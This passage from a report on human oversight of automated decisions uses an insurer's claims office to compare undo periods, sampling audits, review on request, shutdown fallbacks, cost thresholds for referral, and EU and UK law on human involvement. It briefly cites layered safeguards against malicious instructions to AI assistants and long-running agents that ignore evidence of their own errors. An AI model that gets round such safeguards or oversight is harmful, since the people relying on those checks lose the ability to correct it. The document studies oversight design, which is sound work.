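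Undoing an action can cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it afterward, and the undo procedure replaced the file with a saved copy, which removed both edits. A more careful procedure that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. At the insurer, restoring the previous night's database would delete every document customers had uploaded since.

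If the insurer can't restore things exactly as they were, it may still be able to compensate, for instance by following a wrong letter with an apology and a payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that the user isn't falsely reassured. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit permission before any action that has no compensating step, such as sending an email. Such actions may be a small minority. When Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million actions by AI agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Working undo tools are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some means of rolling back in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

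### Sampling audits

In a sampling audit, a person checks some past decisions and uses the results to correct the system or its rules. If nobody acts on what she finds, the past decisions stand and the AI keeps making the same mistakes. She doesn't need to keep pace with the system, which is why *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will become more common as AI systems act more on their own.

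The size of the sample limits what she can find. If a share $p$ of decisions has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of $n$ decisions contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the AI wrongly refuses an injured customer in 1 claim in 1,000, or ten people a day, because it relied on somebody else's medical report. An audit of 300 claims would take one reviewer more than six days and have a probability of $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$ of missing the fault entirely. To reduce that probability to 5%, the insurer would need to sample 2,995 claims, which would occupy all twenty reviewers for just over three days.

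An audit that finds no serious faults is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If 300 random claims contain none, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, or 100 customers a day. This also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she reads. If the true rate is 0.1% and she recognises only 40% of faults, she will find none in 89% of samples of 300 claims.

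A sample is much more likely to catch a fault if it is drawn from the kind of claim where the fault occurs. Suppose all ten faulty decisions come from the 500 claims a day that include handwritten documents. Then 1 in 50 of those claims has a faulty decision, and a sample of 300 of them would miss the fault only about 0.2% of the time. But the insurer has to suspect handwriting first. It should keep part of the sample random, both to catch unsuspected problems and to check the confident decisions that are never referred to a person.

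To find the cause of a fault, the auditor needs a record of how the AI reached the decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an assistant that tells an insurance officer that some damage is covered. The ordinary technical log records that the answer took 1.8 seconds, but not which policy document the assistant used or whether the exclusion clause was in its input. A fuller record would include these details, but it would also create a new store of personal data, so they suggest keeping the full content only for the answers that matter most.

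None of this helps the injured customer unless the insurer also searches its past decisions for the same fault and reopens them.

### Review on request

In this approach, a person reconsiders a decision after someone affected by it objects. Some laws give people a right to this review. It uses staff time only on disputed cases, and it allows the reviewer to consider evidence such as the burst-pipe customer's letter.

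She can use that letter only if she is told that the insurer has refused her claim and that an AI made the decision, and is given reasons she can understand. She can't respond meaningfully to "Your claim does not meet our criteria", but "your policy began on 4 May, after the leak" lets her see the mistake at once. Google makes the same point about explanations, and adds that they matter more where a decision is hard to contest. A diner who dislikes the table an AI picked can ask for another, but a prisoner whom an AI has assessed for parole has few alternatives.

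The customer also needs a form or telephone number that works, and a deadline she can meet. Her appeal should go to a reviewer who comes to the case without preconceptions and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approved the refusal, or who reads the AI's reasoning before opening the letter, is likely to repeat the mistake. If the reviewer can only recommend a change to the department that made the decision, the customer gains little. As a remedy, the insurer should pay the claim, correct the date in its records so that her next claim doesn't fail for the same reason, and compensate her for any loss the delay caused.

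Even a well-run review reaches few of the people it could help. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 100 customers a day, 80 of them read and understand the letter, and a quarter of those 80 object. If reviewers correct three-quarters of the resulting 20 cases, 15 customers get their money. The department can truthfully report a 75% success rate for these reviews, even though 85 of the 100 wrongly refused customers get nothing.

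Some people never learn that there was a decision to object to. A job applicant may hear only that the employer chose someone else, and not that software removed her application before anyone read it. Others know but don't object, because they are ill or busy, can't understand the letter, or assume that the computer was right. People who are overpaid have little reason to object. A small number of objections is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate, and the insurer still needs a random audit to learn about the people who stay silent.

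### Opting out and switching off

Opting out removes one person's case from the AI, whereas switching the AI off removes everyone's. Google believes that people should always be able to avoid the AI in a consumer service, even if they lose some of its benefits. The insurer could put a box on the claim form for customers who want a person to decide. That is a real choice only if the human route is tolerable. If the AI takes five minutes and the reviewers take six weeks, few people will tick the box. Even if only one customer in ten ticks it, the reviewers will get 1,000 claims a day, which is more than they can read.

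Switching off the whole system can cause harm because people may have come to depend on it. If the insurer stops its AI on a Monday morning, 9,040 claims a day go unread, and by Friday evening 45,200 are waiting, including one from a family whose house has burned down and who need money for a place to stay. Google gives the example of an AI system that monitors for danger, where a shutdown without a substitute could cause accidents.

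Driverless cars have a standard response to trouble, called the "minimal risk condition", which is usually to slow down, pull over or stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this reduces the danger of a collision but relies on everyone else being able to get past. They list cases in which stopped vehicles blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews. According to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during the city's power cut and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Someone also has to be able to move a stopped car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who took about 30 seconds to get into one, and then nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car into a garage.

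A prepared fallback is a plan for what happens once the AI is stopped. Google designed one for the AI that controls cooling in its data centres. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes, and ordinary rules can run the cooling instead. An insurer's plan would name the people who may stop the AI and the signs that justify it. It would cover half-finished claims, pay small claims by a simple rule, and move urgent ones to the front of the reviewers' queue. It would also set conditions for restarting the AI. Staff have to practise deciding claims without the AI, since a reviewer who hasn't done so for three years will be slow.

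Google wants a clear approval process, including consultation with those affected, before anyone switches off a system that others depend on. This makes sense for a planned shutdown, but in an emergency the harm could occur before approval is given. The insurer should therefore agree beforehand on the cases in which one person may switch the system off immediately. It may not need to stop the whole system. If the fault affects only refusals, the insurer can let payments continue and send the 800 refusals a day to its reviewers, who have time to check 960.

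### The six approaches side by side

As before, the entries describe the claims office, except where only a vehicle or a software agent fits.

| Approach | If nobody acts | Time cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Decisions take effect | Someone's attention for as long as the system runs | Harm that happens faster than a person can react; single errors that don't move the totals |
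| On-call help | A stuck car or agent waits, unless it finds its own way out | A short answer to each question, with queues when many arrive at once | Trouble that the system doesn't detect |
| Delay or undo period | The decision becomes final when the period ends | A wait for each delayed decision, plus any checks during it | Errors that nobody notices in time; effects that nobody can reverse |
| Sampling audit | Past decisions stand and the system stays as it is | A full reading of each sampled claim | Rare faults; faults that the auditor doesn't recognise |
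| Review on request | The decision stands | A full reading of each disputed claim | People who never learn of the decision or never object; errors in the customer's favour |
| Opting out or switching off | The AI goes on deciding | A full reading of each claim that moves to staff, plus upkeep of the fallback | Harm from the stop itself; faults that give nobody a reason to stop |

Most organisations will want to combine several of these approaches with some that act before the decision. The insurer could send large refusals to a reviewer, hold the other refusal letters for a day, audit a random sample each month and hear objections. Gaube and colleagues describe such layers by their task: some people correct single outputs, others look for patterns and change the system, and others enforce the rules. If two layers each miss 40% of errors, and they fail independently, only 16% of errors get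 past both. Darapaneni and colleagues do a similar calculation for four safeguards against malicious instructions to an AI assistant, and the share of direct attacks that succeed falls from 40% to 6%. They warn that the calculation is wrong if the safeguards share a weakness, such as a language that none of them handles well. At the insurer, the reviewer, the auditor and the person who hears objections might all rely on the same AI summary of the file. If the summary leaves out the plumber's letter, all three will probably miss it, so at least one of them should start from the original documents. People can also rely too much on each other. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two official overseers, they found a risk that it would become unclear who was responsible for what, and concluded that each role needed a clearer definition.

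## When a reviewer should improve decisions, in theory

A reviewer can add errors as well as correct them, so it isn't always worth sending her a claim. Whether it is depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong about the claim, how good she is at judging it, how much harm mistakes do, and how much the review costs.

### The rule for one case

Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong about a claim. The reviewer has a catch rate $d$ and a wrongful-override rate $f$. An uncaught error costs $C$, a wrongful override costs $W$ and the review itself costs $c$. If nobody reviews the claim, the expected cost is $pC$. If somebody does, the expected cost is the price of the review, plus the errors she misses, plus the correct decisions she changes to wrong ones:

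$$c + p(1-d)C + (1-p)fW$$

Review pays when this total is less than $pC$. Subtracting $p(1-d)C$ from both sides leaves $pdC > c + (1-p)fW$, and collecting the terms in $p$ gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{c + fW}{dC + fW}$$

Suppose a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour and spends three minutes on a claim, so that $c$ is 2 euros. She catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions, and either kind of mistake costs 400 euros. The threshold above which review is worthwhile is then a (2 + 12)/(240 + 12), or 5.6%, chance of error. Reviewing a claim with a 20% chance of error saves about 36 euros on average, and reviewing one with a 2% chance loses about 9 euros. Her wrong overrides raise the threshold much more than her pay does. If her time were free, the threshold would fall only to 4.8%, but if she never overrode a correct decision, it would fall to 0.8%.

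The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Say a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 euros, because the customer can't repair the roof, and a wrongful payment costs 200. When the AI refuses a claim, $C$ is 1,000 and $W$ is 200, so the threshold is 1.3%. When it pays one, $C$ is 200 and $W$ is 1,000, so the threshold is 21%. The same reviewer should therefore read a refusal with a 2% chance of being wrong but not a payment with a 20% chance.

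*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. Its rule uses a single cost for any error and a single rate for the errors that remain after review, and it matches the rule above when $C$ and $W$ are equal. The paper also concludes that one confidence threshold won't suit every field.

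Medicine has had a rule of this form for decades. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer defined a testing threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between ruling the disease out and ordering a test. The share of sick patients the test detects corresponds to the catch rate, and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags corresponds to the wrongful-override rate. They also defined an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the insurer, a claim above this threshold is one the AI is so likely to get wrong that a person should decide it from scratch.

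### Ten thousand claims

In the claims office, the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 500 wrong. As before, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions. If they review every claim, they correct 300 errors but add 285, leaving 485, only 15 fewer than with no review. At three minutes per claim, this takes 500 hours a day, and twenty reviewers have only 160.

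Now suppose they review only the 1,000 claims the AI is least certain about, which contain 40% of the errors. They correct 120 of those 200 errors and add 24 new ones. The office ends the day with 404 errors after 50 hours of work. On balance, reviewing a tenth of the claims removes over six times as many errors as reviewing all of them.

This follows from the rule. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and we ignore the reviewer's time, the threshold is an AI error rate of $f/(d+f)$, or 4.8%. The AI is wrong on 20% of the referred claims but on only 3.3% of the other 9,000, so reviewing those 9,000 would add more errors (261) than it corrected (180).

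The result is sensitive to each number. The rows below change one number at a time and show the average number of errors left at the end of the day.

| What changes | No review | Full review | Referral of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 485 | 404 |
| Wrongful-override rate falls to 1% | 500 | 295 | 388 |
| Catch rate falls to 40% | 500 | 585 | 444 |
| Confidence carries no information | 500 | 485 | 498.5 |
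| AI is wrong on only 1% of claims | 100 | 337 | 104.8 |

With a wrongful-override rate of 1%, full review leaves the fewest errors. But it takes 450 more hours than referral and removes 93 more errors, which is nearly five hours per additional error removed. At 40 euros an hour, the extra review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 194 euros.

This kind of break-even figure is useful when nobody knows how much harm an error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates one for consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. Those who also had some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time to catch and undo.

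If the system's confidence doesn't help predict its errors, the 1,000 referred claims are in effect a random sample, and 50 hours of work removes one or two errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026) therefore advises regulated firms to ask a supplier whether the system can flag its likely errors, as well as how accurate it is. It also compares the effort of checking with that of doing the work. A tool that copies dates from forms can be worth using even if somebody checks every output, but in work that depends on judgement, checking may take nearly as long as deciding.

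In the last row of the table, the AI improves while the reviewers stay the same. The reviewers then make decisions worse even on the referred claims, because the AI gets only 4% of those wrong. An insurer that set up its review process for an older model should recalculate when it installs a new one.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in American food benefits. The AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and staff review the flagged cases. When reviewers corrected 60% of the flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, and when they corrected all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases helped more, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. With reviewers who corrected 60% of the flagged errors, it raised the number of jurisdictions reaching the target from 17 to 24.

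### Learning which cases to refer

Sending the AI's least certain cases to a reviewer improves decisions only if the reviewer is better at those cases than the AI. Suppose an insurer's AI is right on 70% of water-damage claims and 70% of claims with handwritten invoices, while its reviewers are right on 90% of the water-damage claims but only 65% of the handwritten ones. A confidence threshold treats the two groups alike, although the insurer should send reviewers only the water-damage claims.

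In *learning to defer*, engineers train the AI on the reviewers' record as well as on the right answers, so that it can also learn whom to leave a case to. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, need only samples of the expert's decisions for this. They train a classifier, which decides the case, together with a "rejector", which passes it on. One can do both in a single model by adding "defer" to its list of possible outputs. If $q_k$ is the probability the model assigns to output $k$, $y$ is the right answer and $m$ is the reviewer's answer, the training loss for one past claim is

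$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Training minimises this number. The first term shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer. The second counts only when the reviewer was right, and it shrinks as the model puts more probability on deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, which means minimising it leads to the best division of work, given enough data and a flexible enough model. When all mistakes are equally bad, the best division is to defer exactly when the reviewer is more likely than the AI to be right.

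*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that later researchers have extended the method to several experts and to tasks with numerical answers. It also points out that, despite the earlier guarantees, training with a limited type of model could miss a perfect division of work even if a model of that type could achieve it.

The insurer would need past claims for which it has both the reviewers' own answers and the correct answers. It would also have to assume that reviewers will keep behaving as they did on those claims, which is doubtful once they review only difficult claims all day.

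### What the reviewer has to know

It is easy to show that people do better with AI than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by copying it, in which case accuracy gives no reason to keep the person. Complementarity is a harder standard because it requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. The READY researchers cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

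To correct an error, the reviewer needs something the AI lacked, such as a document, a skill or a phone call with the customer. If 60% of the AI's errors come from forged invoices that fool people too, a reviewer who catches all the rest has a catch rate of only 40%. In the table above, that rate turns full review from a small gain into a loss of 85 decisions a day.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that a second opinion adds much more when it rests on separate evidence. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the two had read the same X-ray and always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be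 6.5% after both flags.

People tend to treat such agreement as confirmation anyway, a mistake called correlation neglect. A small version of Amin and colleagues' model shows the effect. The insurer wants to estimate a repair cost from several sources, each with an independent error of variance 1. The reviewer averages the invoice and the photographs, which gives her estimate an error variance of 0.50. The AI averages the same two sources and a price list, which gives a variance of 0.33. She then combines the two estimates as though they came from separate evidence, weighting each by its number of sources. This counts the invoice and photographs twice and gives a variance of 0.36. The result is better than her own estimate, but the insurer would do better to use the AI's alone.

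If she has also phoned the plumber, she and the AI have three sources each, two of them shared. Each estimate alone has a variance of 0.33. Combining them lowers the variance to 0.28, even though she still counts the shared sources twice, because the call gave her a source the AI lacks.

Amin and colleagues call the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has the *overlap*, which is two-thirds in both versions of the example. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. They argue that overlap stays about the same as AI models improve, as long as the models draw on the same pool of information. In their model, full automation eventually becomes the best arrangement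 at every level of overlap if people don't get better at using the AI's advice. An insurer could delay that point by giving reviewers sources that the AI doesn't have.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found that combined human and AI judgments can be more accurate than either alone, even when one is better than the other, provided that the gap in accuracy is within a limit. The limit depends on how closely the human's and the AI's confidence scores are correlated.

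Good calibration by both the person and the AI isn't enough either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI each give a calibrated probability. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two alone, unless the rule essentially always follows the person or essentially always follows the AI. An invented record of 200 claims shows how this can happen.

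| AI's probability that the claim is valid | Reviewer's probability | Claims | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 100 claims that each rates at 90% are valid, as are 40 of the 100 that each rates at 40%. Each alone gets 150 claims right. Combining them by following whichever is more confident gets only 140 right, because it pays all 20 claims on which they disagree, and all 20 are invalid. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

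The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't imply that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which it can work. One is independence, which the arrangement with two separate readings is meant to achieve. The other is a record of how the two decision-makers perform together. An insurer with the table above would learn to refuse a claim whenever they disagree, and would get 160 claims right.

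Certainty is also an exception. The insurer can safely let the AI decide and have the reviewer override it only when she is certain, for example because she can read the start date on the policy. If she is only 95% sure, overriding the AI is not guaranteed to be safe, because she might be wrong much more than 5% of the time when the AI disagrees with her.

### How much review an AI needs

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out the best division of labour for one task and then tested it. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing a calibrated estimate of the probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had or could look up information the estimate didn't reflect. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had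 copied its answer, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

The best design therefore let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and referred the rest to people. In the test, this design was right on 74.9% of statements, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's estimate in view. Hiding the estimate from people on the referred statements made almost no difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from combining their judgments on the same statement.

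In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the design for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The share of statements referred to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a given estimate the same way whichever model produced it. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that 12 involved wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so even the 0.4-point gain is uncertain.

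An organisation choosing between AI systems needs to know how much review each would require. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to measure this, called READY, and apply it to 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent searches a patient's records to establish whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence, and a person reviews the case if the confidence is below a threshold. If a share $e$ of cases goes to review, the agent is right on a share $a$ of the others, and reviewed cases end up right at a rate $a_h$, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

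$$R = (1-e)\,a + e\,a_h$$

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5's confidence is higher for the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4's about 60%, where chance would be 50%. Across the 16 agents, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a hospital could not have worked out how many reviewers to hire from accuracy scores alone.

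The exact percentages are less reliable than the general point, because some agents used only a few different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and could pass only if people reviewed everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

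More importantly, no person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. If an agent were wrong on half of the cases it referred, reviewers with the claims office's rates would get only 78.5% right. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got 67.7% right, but GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%, so an agent with better confidence scores can also pass with less accurate reviewers.

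### Rates that change and values without a price

All of these calculations treat the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate as fixed, but both depend on how the review is arranged, including the reviewer's workload. Full review in the claims office takes 500 hours. If the insurer does it in the 160 hours it has, the catch rate is unlikely to stay at 60%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

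Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which AI reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. Reviewers that had been told the rate was 3% looked up less and let more errors through. People may not react the same way, but participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. As an AI improves, the people who check it could therefore catch a smaller share of its errors.

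Referral also changes the rates, because reviewers see more errors and harder claims. If the 1,000 referred claims made them more suspicious, their catch rate might rise to 70% and their wrongful-override rate to 6%. The office would then end the day with 408 errors instead of 404. The insurer therefore has to measure both rates under its reviewers' actual working conditions, including the queue.

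Software agents fit the rule poorly, because a long task has no single decision to review. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault. Half the faults occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but the agents usually didn't act on it. A reviewer who sees only the final output has to find a mistake that the agent has since built on, so her catch rate depends on when she looks and how much of the record she sees.

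The rule also requires a numerical cost for everything that matters. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that costs can be psychological and social, so the insurer could add a customer's distress at an automated refusal to the cost of leaving a claim to the AI. That doesn't answer the family who want a person to decide the claim for their burned-down house, because they aren't asking to be compensated for distress. The insurer can respect their wish only by deciding in advance that a person will handle such claims and applying the rule to the rest.

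## What laws and regulators accept as human involvement

The law may limit an insurer's choice of which claims a person handles. Privacy law, the EU's AI Act and sector-specific rules require human involvement in some decisions, but they define it differently. These definitions are good evidence of what a society will accept, but not of what works, because few legislators had data on how often reviewers catch errors, and a reviewer can satisfy a statute without correcting any.

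### Decisions that software may not take alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person has a meaningful part in it. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

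A claims office in the EU could therefore make full payments automatically and have its staff decide every refusal, since they have time to read all 800 a day. Or it could automate the refusals under an exception and offer review on request. The second option is risky because, under European regulators' guidance, automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work. An insurer whose staff handled refusals by hand last year will struggle to show that no such method exists.

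An organisation might also try to escape the ban by splitting a decision in two. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached their score, and it answered only in outline. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close a gap in which the agency that calculated the score owed the customer no explanation and the bank had to explain a score it didn't understand.

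By the same reasoning, if the insurer's staff refuse nearly everyone who gets a high fraud score from a supplier's software, the score may count as the decision even though a person signs each letter. The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. *What is ADM?* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that an organisation can easily misjudge whether a person took part in the decision at the right point if it misidentifies what the decision is.

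The Dutch data protection regulator has tried to define meaningful human intervention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on scientific literature, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience. It also used the AI Act's article on human oversight to interpret the older privacy law. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. An insurance reviewer who sees only the AI's two-line summary could not consider all of those factors.

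### The Uber fine

In its biggest case on the subject, the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for using software to suspend and close drivers' accounts and for telling drivers too little about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator, attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention". Between 2018 and 2022, the software suspended accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated drivers too low, and it closed accounts permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The fine became public on 21 August 2026, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*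 followed on 8 October.

Only one GDPR fine has been larger than Uber's, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company replied that the regulator had examined policies it dropped years ago, and that drivers now get human reviews and a chance to appeal. No court has given a final judgment, so for now the fine is evidence of how a regulator reads the law. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis of the GDPR fines announced so far, which total 7.1 billion euros. Courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, nearly 40% of that sum.

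Since nobody at Uber took part in these decisions, the regulator didn't have to settle how much participation would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had come closer to addressing that question in April 2023, in a case brought by other drivers. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' dismissals, but the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act. A company therefore needs evidence of what its reviewer did, not just a name in the file.

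The European Commission's proposed "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025 would loosen the rule. PPC Land explains that it would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could make the same decision, which would remove the insurer's main difficulty with automated refusals.

### Automation with a right to challenge it

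On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The regulator describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

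Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Such a decision requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case it must also be necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law. The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance. Article 22C lets an organisation automate other significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

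A British insurer may therefore let its AI refuse the burst-pipe claim if the customer can have a person review the decision. It would be harder for the insurer to let the AI refuse an injured customer's claim that depends on a medical report.

The UK has in effect made review on request the main protection for most significant decisions. In the claims office, however, this kind of review returned money to only 15 of every 100 wrongly refused customers. Part of the problem is that some people don't know they can ask. PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. British figures may differ, but the UK rules depend more heavily on people knowing their rights.

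### The UK regulator's tests

An organisation can avoid the safeguards altogether if a person is meaningfully involved, so the definition matters a great deal. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, expects that person to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
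- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors

She should do this for every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Her review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. However, software that only applies a simple rule that a person set isn't making a decision of its own.

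A handler who decides with AI advice can pass these tests, and so can a reviewer who approves each output, if she really examines it. Under referral, only the claims that reach a person pass. The other 9,040 a day are solely automated, however well the insurer has set its threshold. Sampling audits and live monitoring of totals don't change that. Review on request comes too late to change it, although it is one of the safeguards the insurer must then provide. This doesn't make referral unlawful in the UK, but the insurer can't describe the whole system as human decision-making just because twenty people handle a tenth of the claims.

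The draft sets no minimum review time or catch rate. A trained reviewer with full authority and 58 seconds per claim meets most of the list, and it is hard to prove whether she considers the relevant factors. The regulator wants organisations to record how the person was involved, which would help if the record showed more than clicks. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, and its *Meaningful human involvement*, from a study of recruiters, asks whether a person has real influence before the decision applies.

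The draft guidance was still not final on 13 November, when the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described it as forthcoming. The previous guidance will remain available until the new version is ready (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is due later, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. The regulator has asked companies for evidence about AI agents to inform that code (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

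UK law requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. The rules on automation don't apply if the process gives a human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if the person would never use it. The police have a different exemption, which lets them withhold the usual safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would obstruct an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, so the suspect, unlike the insurance customer, gets a review without asking for one.

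### Two narrower rules

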